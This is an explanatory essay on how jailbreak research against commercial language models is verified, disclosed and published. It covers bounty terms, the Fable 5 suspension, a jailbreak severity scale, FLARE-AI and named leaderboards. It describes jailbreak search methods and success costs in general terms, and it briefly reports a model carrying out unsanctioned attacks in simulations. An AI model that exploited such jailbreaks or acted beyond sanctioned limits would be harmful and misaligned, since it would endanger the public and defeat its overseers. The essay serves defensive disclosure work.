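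Publishing the 20 templates would be a bad way to restore equality, because some may still work on other products and people who submit jailbreaks to a bounty may expect confidentiality. Anthropic could instead let an outside team run the private jailbreaks under supervision and publish the results without an Anthropic veto. The two government institutes have the expertise, but they would partly be checking their own contributions.

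Secrecy in bounty programmes also affects who can do this research. A student studying jailbroken models may have only old attacks to work with, while the developer's employees can use the latest ones. Rando makes a related complaint that companies' increasingly closed systems are harder for scientists to evaluate. Even when a developer has good reasons to withhold jailbreaks, doing so gives it control over which questions anyone can use them to answer.

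### Checking a result without publishing it

The easiest remedy is to choose requests whose answers are safe to print. Souly and colleagues selected requests that a non-expert with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a full response would give an attacker little that they couldn't find with a search engine. They also avoided questions about details of subjects such as child abuse and torture. Authors who use such requests can print complete responses and still withhold the jailbreak, which Souly and colleagues recognise as the larger risk. However, these responses, like any mild example, can't support claims about weapons.

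Nguyen and colleagues say that when material must stay private, researchers should preserve the information an auditor would need and handle sensitive outputs appropriately. They don't specify an arrangement, and the several possible ones support different conclusions.

| Remedy | What it can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential review of artefacts | Whether the scores fit the responses | Whether the authors submitted every run |
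| Independent auditor | Whether logs, code and responses agree, and whether the jailbreak works in a live test | How it behaved on a version that the developer has since changed |
| Gated dataset | Whether many approved researchers agree with the scores | Whether the dataset is complete |
| Replication by a second team | Whether the jailbreak works for other people and on new requests | The original figure, if the model has changed |
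| Release after a delay | Whether the scores hold up when anybody can read the responses | Anything during the delay |

Confidential review would catch the error in the invented example, as long as the reviewer chose which responses to read. A random 100 of the 285 flagged responses would contain about 67 errors, give or take seven or eight. Reading them at three minutes each would take five hours, which is a lot to ask of an unpaid reviewer but not unreasonable. Even a sample of 20 would show that something had gone badly wrong. But the reviewer couldn't tell whether the researchers had run the experiment five times and submitted the best run.

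An auditor with access to the original logs is more likely to find missing runs, though dishonest authors could withhold logs too. Readers then have to trust the auditor, who may have ties to the authors, as MLCommons' code reviewer did. A paper's claim to be "independently verified" is weak evidence unless the auditor also publishes who paid for the audit, how many responses they read and how often they disagreed with the scores.

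A gated dataset lets more people examine the examples, including people with expertise that the first reviewer lacked, and it remains useful after publication. But if the authors control access, they can turn away their critics. A university archive or another third party would be a better choice, and could publish how many applications it had refused and why.

Replication by a second team is the best test of whether a jailbreak works. The second team should choose some of its own requests and use its own scoring, since rerunning the authors' code with the authors' judge model would also repeat their mistakes. If a competent team can rebuild the method from the paper's description alone, withholding the prompt has barely weakened the evidence, but it has also protected the public less than the authors hoped. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the team may have misunderstood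 the method or the developer may have fixed the flaw. Replication is most worthwhile when the authors claim a universal jailbreak against a strong guardrail, because governments and customers may act on the result.

Delayed release can let everyone check the scores, even if the developer has withdrawn the model, but it is less useful for rerunning the jailbreak. With a hosted model, the fix that makes a template safer to print usually stops anyone from reproducing the original success. Researchers can still rerun the test on an open-weight model, but waiting doesn't make the template any safer. Authors can reasonably release the harmless transcripts with the paper and the template only after a fix, if at all. They should also deposit both with somebody who will still be there on the release date, because students graduate and project websites disappear.

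## What happens when researchers tell the developer first?

Many AI companies have no channel for researchers to report a jailbreak before publishing it, and several of the largest accept reports of other flaws but exclude jailbreaks.

### What 264 companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and left out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website or sell advice about AI. They looked for each company's reporting channels on bug-bounty platforms, on the web and in a collection of security.txt files, in which website owners list a contact for reporting flaws. They then checked the company's own site. They counted an email address as a channel, even if the company gave no other information.

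| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No public channel for reporting any flaw | 96 of 264 companies | 36% |
| Policy mentions AI flaws | 48 of 264 companies | 18% |
| Jailbreaks are in scope | 3 of the 11 policies that mention them | 27% |

The last percentage, 27 per cent, is a share of only the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, of which three accepted reports and eight excluded them. Those three companies are about 1 per cent of the 264 AI companies. The true share that accepts jailbreak reports is probably higher, since a company may accept a report that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed AI-specific flaws under a policy that doesn't mention AI.

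Companies were much more willing to accept reports of other attacks on models. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, ten put it in scope. Ten policies mentioned model extraction, which means copying a model without permission, and nine of them put it in scope. Google explained that its models contain valuable intellectual property. Model extraction costs the company money, whereas the victim of a jailbreak is usually somebody outside the company.

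The 36 per cent figure also combines types of company with very different rates. Sixty-eight per cent of the companies that sell data-science platforms had no channel, compared with 8 per cent of those that provide models. Researchers who jailbreak a well-known chatbot will therefore usually find an address for reporting it, but the company may not want the report. Piao and colleagues placed Google and Meta among nine "active supporters" of AI flaw reporting, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that both companies explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

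Piao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, and these policies change often. At least 20 companies revised theirs in 2024 to deal with AI, so authors need to check the current terms each time they report a jailbreak.

### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

In the policy that Piao and colleagues read, Google's reasons were that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

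The first reason doesn't make much sense for jailbreaks, because somebody who obtains instructions for a weapon in their own session can use them on people who have never used the product. It makes sense for ordinary websites, where a bug that exposes only your own data harms nobody else.

The second reason is better. If nobody can remove the underlying weakness, a company that pays for every new jailbreak could keep paying for small variations indefinitely. OpenAI argued similarly that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This is a reason not to pay for each finding, but a company can still read reports without paying for them. Even one report can be useful, as the rapid-response filter described earlier showed.

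Other companies had more practical objections to AI flaws in general. Eight wanted evidence of real impact, and five excluded problems that they couldn't reproduce. Researchers can address the second objection by reporting how often a jailbreak works. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that a claim about a machine-learning model has to meet a statistical standard that an ordinary software bug does not. A developer will find it harder to dismiss 40 successes in 100 attempts on a stated version of the model than one alarming transcript, particularly if the researchers include the failures.

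Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark a response as unsafe or report it as illegal, but can't describe the method that produced it. Users who choose the first option get no acknowledgement, and those who choose the second are told that completing the form doesn't guarantee any action. The buttons may work well for collecting bad answers from ordinary users, but they are nearly useless to a researcher who needs to explain how a universal jailbreak works.

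### What bounties ask for in return

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Both run bounty programs for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)" without the company's express consent. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

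There is a good argument for secrecy here. A leak before the fix could help somebody cause serious harm, and instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous even after the fix. A developer that invites strangers to extract such instructions has to control what they do with them.

That argument supports permanent secrecy for the model's answers, and perhaps for the prompts, but not for the fact that somebody found a universal jailbreak in March and the company fixed it in May. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly the same division. Agreements would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait. They could also tell governments, and any other developer whose models are affected.

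The exception for other developers matters most for the public. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models and its finder submits it to one company's bounty, the terms don't clearly allow the finder to warn the other two. The same developers are less restrictive about ordinary security flaws. A survey of reporting systems by the *FLARE-AI* team found that the security programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all allowed public disclosure.

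Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often against criteria that the researcher can't see. A company that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers has a reason to grade jailbreaks as less severe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers could overrule the expert, but they would have to sign the decision, and the company would publish how often they overruled the expert. The pair also want programmes to stay open all year, because some bounties last only a month or two and cover a single product.

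As a longer-term measure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party clearinghouse. It would accept jailbreaks from anyone who passed an identity check, grade them all by one standard, and warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each model's developer took to fix reported jailbreaks.

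Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks and would benefit from these changes. Their quotations from the terms are more reliable than their account of the developers' motives. For instance, they suggest that companies may ignore reports because a written record of a risk could help someone sue for negligence. Legal scholars have warned of that incentive since 2024, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no case where it has been shown to explain a developer's silence, which could also result from having too few staff to answer reports.

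Strict terms may also discourage some of the reports developers want. When OpenAI opened a biological-weapons bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, were mostly critical. One was interested in the subject but called the agreement "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of what skilled testers will do, but Anthropic has also argued that researchers without a legitimate and well-paid channel may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

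### How individual reports have fared

Carlini and colleagues, whose smooth disclosure to OpenAI was mentioned earlier, had found a way to extract part of a commercial model. Extraction threatens the developer's property, and almost every policy that mentions it accepts reports of it. Researchers who report a jailbreak may not be treated the same way.

An earlier team, Boucher and colleagues, reported a weakness that affected several companies' language systems and received little response. Piao and colleagues write that most of the companies had not fixed it at the time.

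Barton-Cooper got even less of a response from xAI, now SpaceXAI, which sent only an automated reply when he reported a universal jailbreak in October 2025. He sent the report to the company's safety address because its bounty programme excludes problems with its models and directs researchers there. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

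Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has more standing with developers because it tests models for several of them before release and knows people at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their guardrails and don't promise to act. The two have often needed personal contacts to get a report to the right team. A doctoral student without such contacts would presumably find this harder.

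These accounts can't show how often companies respond, because a researcher whose report led to a quick fix has less reason to write an essay about it. Piao and colleagues didn't measure this either, since they read policies and did not send any test reports. They found that 65 per cent of the policies that mention AI contain a commitment on response times, compared with 31 per cent of the others. Nobody has checked whether the companies keep to those commitments.

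### The Fable 5 suspension

A private report about one jailbreak led the US government to restrict two versions of the same Anthropic model on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. Claude Fable 5 had strong guardrails and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which is used to notify a single company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to the models. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

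*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon used a jailbreak to get past the guardrails and had the model identify a number of software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit it. The public has seen little of the evidence for these findings.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding from the first day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called it a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had supplied only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer can prevent every such jailbreak, and that nobody could release a new model if each one justified a recall. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

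The administration thought Anthropic had been slow to act. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the government had warned the company and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

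Both accounts could be true. A company that considers a finding trivial will refuse to withdraw a product over it, and officials who consider the finding dangerous will see the refusal as reckless. The two sides disagreed about marginal uplift, or how much the jailbreak added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration code, which would mean the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new.

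Those tests are weaker evidence than Anthropic implies. The company ran them itself, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they can't show what the same jailbreak might have produced on a harder target. Anthropic is also the source of the claim that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that its guardrails were extraordinarily strong.

The government has published even less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he wouldn't confirm or deny whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

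The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that he listed commitments from Anthropic in a letter seen by Reuters, including a commitment to find and address security risks proactively. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

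That took 18 days, well within the recommended 60 to 90. It shows that a developer with enough motivation can block a specific jailbreak in weeks. But this developer was working under a government order with its product switched off, and most won't be, so the case is a poor guide to how quickly others will act.

Anthropic did not say in either statement whether Amazon's researchers had contacted it before the government heard of their work. If they hadn't, the company lost the private period for repairs that coordinated disclosure is supposed to provide. If they had, the company had at most three days after the public release to make repairs.

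### A severity scale and a new reporting channel

Anthropic responded to the episode by drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its partners in the work include Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores. Anthropic called the scale an early draft when it published the details.

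| What the scale measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The results match or speed up an expert's work |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works within a try or two |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

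The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level, for example if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this idea, which is marginal uplift under a different name, with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, because the example assumes no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

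The fourth score, discoverability, depends on whether researchers publish the jailbreak. A new jailbreak that they report privately and keep secret scores zero, but the same jailbreak gets the full score if they print the template. That is reasonable, since more attackers can use a published jailbreak, but the scoring also lets a developer cite its own scale when it asks researchers to stay silent.

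The scale wouldn't have resolved the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic said there was no capability gain, which would have made the finding CJS-0, but officials who doubted that account would have doubted the score too. The rule against lowering a level is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the developer assigns the four scores in the first place.

Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposes in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government handle these reports. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive them, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other developers' models and judge its severity. Any public disclosure would also need their approval. Testing on other models would have been valuable in June because it would have independently checked Anthropic's main claim. The power to approve disclosure is harder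 to defend. Academic authors currently need nobody's permission to publish unless they have signed an agreement requiring it, and an agency could use this power to delay papers that are embarrassing but not dangerous.

Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, hosted by the bug-bounty company HackerOne. It pays nothing, but its terms are much looser than those of the weapons bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. They would like Anthropic to offer the same terms for biological weapons and other subjects. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic badly needed to show a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. Another explanation is that many cyber findings help defenders repair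 software, while instructions for a pathogen seldom help defenders. But that would justify keeping only the instructions secret, not the existence of the jailbreak.

Anthropic may pass on what researchers report through any of its channels. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

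### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a jailbreak usually breaks the developer's terms of use, which forbid users to seek harmful outputs, so a researcher who reports the jailbreak is usually admitting to a breach. A safe harbour removes that problem if it covers the work. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18 per cent of those that don't.

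Those clauses may protect fewer jailbreak researchers than the figure suggests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a policy's safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks if the policy lists them as out of scope. Even a broad clause binds only the company that wrote it, so researchers who try one template on five companies' models need to check five sets of terms. No company can promise that a prosecutor will take the same view.

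In 2025, a large group of researchers proposed a broader remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper names three obstacles to fixing flaws in AI systems: researchers have no habit of reporting them, there are few places to report them, and outside testers have no legal protection. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises the proposals. Researchers would follow a checklist for good-faith testing and file reports in a standard form. Developers would protect researchers who did so and pay bounties for flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected.

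The checklist and the legal protection depend on each other. A developer is more likely to promise not to sue if a published standard of conduct gives it a way to tell careful researchers from attackers posing as researchers. But the proposal remains voluntary, and more than a year later *FLARE-AI* still described researchers' liability as a difficult, open question.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the reporting part of that proposal. Several of the same researchers began by comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws, from developers, security agencies and public databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and classified harms in incompatible ways. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The team found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may share the flaw, so a researcher who wanted to warn everyone had to fill in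 many overlapping forms.

A researcher using FLARE-AI fills in one form, which has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows only the questions that fit the case. If the report involves sexual images of children, the site directs the researcher to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise, it produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. Researchers can download the file and send it themselves, or choose recipients from the list. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

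One possible recipient is CERT/CC, the coordination group described earlier. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses for software flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and issue a notice about it.

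*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the newly launched FLARE-AI on 1 July as a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For reports to other organisations, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to send. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but this does not commit them to acting on the reports they receive. FLARE-AI's developers have tested the form with security researchers who had real flaws to report, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

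Sending one report to many places also raises the risk of a leak. The FLARE-AI paper acknowledges that attackers might try to exploit a system that gathers unfixed flaws. For a dangerous jailbreak, it would be safer to give the template only to developers whose models it works on, and to send a short summary to other recipients, such as public incident databases, which don't need the template.

### When nobody answers

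Whether researchers get an answer depends largely on what their first message says. According to the *FLARE-AI* study, developers need to know the model, the version and whether the researcher used the website, a programming interface or another company's product. They also need to know whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients called publication status critical for deciding what to handle first, but only two of the 12 systems asked for it. Researchers should therefore put their planned publication date near the top of the report, even if the form has no space for it.

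Suppose researchers report a universal jailbreak on 1 March, plan to publish on 30 May, and have received only an automated reply by 8 March. They should write again, to the security address as well as the safety address, and ask anyone they know at the company to find the right team. If another two weeks pass without an answer, they should take the case to CERT/CC, either directly or through FLARE-AI. They should also warn the other developers whose models are affected, and should have done so on 1 March if they knew then which models those were.

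CERT/CC may decide not to act. It has long experience with software flaws but less with jailbreaks that produce dangerous text without breaking into anything, and it can't compel a developer to fix one. The researchers may reach 30 May with no reply from anybody.

If the developer still hasn't replied, researchers have little reason to wait longer, since an embargo achieves little when nobody is working on a fix. They should retest the jailbreak before publishing, because some developers fix problems without replying. If it still works, the silence is a reason to publish the finding, so that users know the guardrail fails and the developer has ignored a warning, but it doesn't justify printing a working template. The paper should give the date of each message, any replies and the result of the last test.

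Researchers can instead submit the jailbreak to the developer's bounty program, where someone has to read it, but they should check the confidentiality terms first. If the agreement covers all findings and has no end date, signing it could prevent them from publishing the paper.

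## Should papers name the commercial models they tested?

Researchers who test a commercial chatbot have to decide how to refer to it in their paper. They can "anonymise" it in several ways, and the choice affects who can still check the result.

| Form | Example | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | "ExampleChat 4.2, paid programming interface, 3–9 March 2026" | Anybody with an account, while that version is available |
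| Developer without the version | "A recent ExampleCorp model" | Only the authors |
| Coded label | "Model A" | Only the authors |
| Coded label with a key | "Model A", with the name given to the developer, reviewers or an auditor | Whoever holds the key |

Naming the developer without the model version is usually the worst choice. It casts doubt on all the company's products, and customers can't tell whether the one they use is affected.

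A key that matches labels such as "Model A" to product names has different uses depending on who has it. A developer can find out that its product is affected and fix it. A reviewer can check that the authors tested a product people use, and an auditor with the logs can confirm that "Model A" is the same product throughout the paper.

Authors who plan to release the key to their anonymised model names later can publish a hash of it now, as Verdult, Garcia and Ege did with their car-key manuscript. But a plain hash of a product name doesn't hide the name, because a reader can hash the name of every chatbot on the market and look for a match. Authors can prevent this by adding a long random string to the key before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until they release the key.

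### Why authors leave names out

The most common worry is that attackers will use the names to find the weakest product. The names help them more if that product would be hard to find without the paper. They would be valuable if there were hundreds of products and each took a week to test, but if there are five leading chatbots and an account costs $20, an attacker can try them all.

Authors may also fear losing access if they name a company's model. Serious testing of guardrails often requires things that ordinary customers can't get. OpenAI, for example, gave the UK government's testers unreleased prototypes of its guardrails, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on its policies. A company can stop offering such help to anyone who embarrasses it. An academic with an ordinary paid account has less to lose, though a bounty's confidentiality terms may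 forbid publication.

Database researchers have long had legal reasons not to name the products they test. In 1983 David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that forbade customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies adopted similar terms. These terms, which researchers call DeWitt clauses, are one reason why database papers compare a "System X" with a "System Y".

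The anonymity in those papers protected the researchers from a lawsuit and the companies from comparison, but it didn't help people choosing a database. Jailbreak researchers may not face the same restriction, but they would need to read each product's terms to find out. MLCommons found no ban on benchmarking in the licences of the eight open-weight systems it named, though a hosted service may have stricter terms.

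Finally, some authors don't want readers to treat a small or old test as a ranking. Owiredu-Ashley's 15 conversations with three models, for example, are far too few to show which is safest. This is a good reason not to compare the models, but a weak reason to hide their names, since calling them Models A, B and C doesn't make a ranking any more reliable.

### What readers lose

If a paper calls a commercial model only "Model A", nobody outside the research team can rerun the test, before or after the model is updated. So if the developer claims a year later to have fixed its guardrails, readers have no earlier result to compare with a new one.

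When a paper doesn't name the commercial models it tested, customers aren't warned about the unsafe ones. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils would want to know that one of the candidates explains how to make explosives when a pupil words the question cleverly, but it can't learn this from a paper that refers only to "several commercial chatbots".

Anonymity also spreads the blame evenly. When a paper reports that three of four unnamed chatbots failed, readers can't tell the company that spent heavily on guardrails from the three that didn't, so its competitors have less reason to spend more.

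A manufacturer can take years to fix a problem when the public doesn't know that its product is affected. In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that somebody connected to a car's internal network could disable its brakes. They told the manufacturer but didn't name it in their paper, partly because they thought other makers' cars had similar weaknesses. In 2015 Wired identified the car as a Chevrolet Impala and reported that General Motors had taken almost five years to protect its vehicles fully.

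Naming the car might not have helped much, because General Motors had no easy way to update the software in cars already on the road. Anonymity may also have kept some imitators away. But owners spent those years unable to ask whether their car was safe, and the company faced no public pressure to hurry. Developers can change a hosted chatbot in days or weeks, so they have a weaker claim to years of anonymity.

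### The UK institute's colour codes

The best-known anonymised results come from the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In May 2024 it tested five language models from major developers, which *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* identifies only as the Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow models.

The guardrail results cover all of these except Yellow. Without a jailbreak, most models seldom complied with harmful questions, but Green answered up to 28 per cent of a private set. The testers then developed one jailbreak for each model, tuning it on a small set of questions and measuring it on others. Within five attempts, every model complied at least once with almost every question. The jailbreaks didn't make the models noticeably worse at answering harmless questions on similar subjects, so the harmful answers may well have been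 accurate.

UK AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model but didn't explain why it had withheld the models' names from everyone else. DailyAI, a news site, called the anonymity unusual for academic research and speculated that the government thought naming models could harm its relations with AI companies. That is plausible, but nobody has published evidence for it. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers couldn't tell whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

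Readers didn't need the models' names to understand the main finding. If every model tested fails, a minister or a journalist can conclude that guardrails were generally weak in 2024. The result for Green is different because it concerns people who used no jailbreak. Green's customers had the most reason to want that figure, but they couldn't know it was about their product.

News outlets also claimed more about the unnamed models than the institute had published. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* called them "four of the most used generative AI chatbots", although the institute's post had described them only as models from major developers that were already in public use. DailyAI reported that all five models were highly vulnerable, although the guardrail results covered only four.

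The colours may not have hidden the models' names very well, because each model kept its colour in every test. Yellow gave incomplete answers to science questions more often than the others. Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40 per cent of the short computer tasks, while Green completed less than 10 per cent. Some of the test questions were public, so anyone with access to the likely models could have run those questions and looked for the same pattern. New random labels for each test would have prevented this, but readers could not then have seen whether the more capable models also had stronger safeguards.

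### Guardrail tests and capability tests since 2024

Six months later the institute published guardrail results for a named model, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It and its American counterpart had tested the model and given Anthropic their findings before its release. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the American team got past the guardrails in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks. The British team used public and private jailbreaks and routinely got past the guardrails. Neither summary gave a success rate, and both teams stressed that other companies' guardrails had similar weaknesses.

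A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) named OpenAI's o1 in an evaluation that covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but not guardrails.

In September 2025, UK AISI left the details of its testing to the developers. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* names Anthropic and OpenAI as partners and directs readers to their own accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* discloses that the government testers built an automated system that produced a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's account names ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as products whose guardrails UK AISI had tested. This gives the public some names, but each company decides which of its own failures to describe.

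In December 2025, UK AISI went back to anonymous results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of work on more than 30 systems. The institute writes that it doesn't intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It found a universal jailbreak for every system whose guardrails it tested. An expert needed ten minutes and an already public weakness to jailbreak one system, but needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak for another released six months later.

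These figures show that guardrails can improve a great deal. However, UK AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, which it didn't name. The government and the developers it told therefore know which developers have weak guardrails, but customers don't.

UK AISI is much more willing to name models when it reports what they can do. Its index of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists 2026 evaluations of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. Some of the results are unflattering. In September 2026, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

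One possible reason for the difference is that attackers can't use a capability score to find out which product is easiest to misuse. Fear of losing access is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic was still giving the institute in-depth access in September 2025, ten months after the institute had named an Anthropic model as easy to jailbreak. But the developers may have agreed to these publications in advance, and a small university team has less bargaining power than a government.

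### FAR.AI's named leaderboard

FAR.AI took the opposite approach in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared the guardrails of four companies' flagship models and named every model. They tested requests on five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

Timm and colleagues built 1,500 jailbreaks by combining techniques that were mostly public already. A computer chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500. To be tested on all 72 requests on a subject, a jailbreak first had to work on at least four of eight requests, and then on at least 12 of 24. The researchers counted it as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72.

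| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Only a lower bound |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Only a lower bound |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences this large mostly remove the usual worry about ranking products from small samples.

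The names also let readers follow a product over time. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before they tested its successor, Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, but none of the ten qualified as universal on Grok 4.5. On the other four subjects, the newer version had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one. Because the paper names both versions, SpaceXAI's customers can see that the company seems to have improved one guardrail and neglected the rest.

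FAR.AI kept the jailbreak details more private than the model names. The public version of its report omits operational details of the successful jailbreaks and prints two abridged transcripts. The affected developers received the full transcripts and saw an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their guardrails. The disclosure statement doesn't give how long they had. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can apply for the unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

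Timm and colleagues themselves warn that someone refused by one model could shop around for another, and naming the models could make this easier. An attacker with similar tools who didn't know which of the four was weakest could spend $300 on each. At $58 per universal jailbreak, that would almost certainly be enough to find one for Grok 4.5, so the leaderboard would save this attacker at most the $900 spent on the other three. Attackers without such tools would save more time, but they would still have to find a jailbreak that works.

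The zeros for the two stronger models don't rule out universal jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3 per cent of all combinations could still work, by the usual 95 per cent standard. With more than 100 million possible combinations, up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain for each model. The tests also left out methods that repeatedly adjust a jailbreak in response to the model's answers, which can be more effective against strong guardrails. Timm and colleagues accept that passing their tests doesn't make a model secure.

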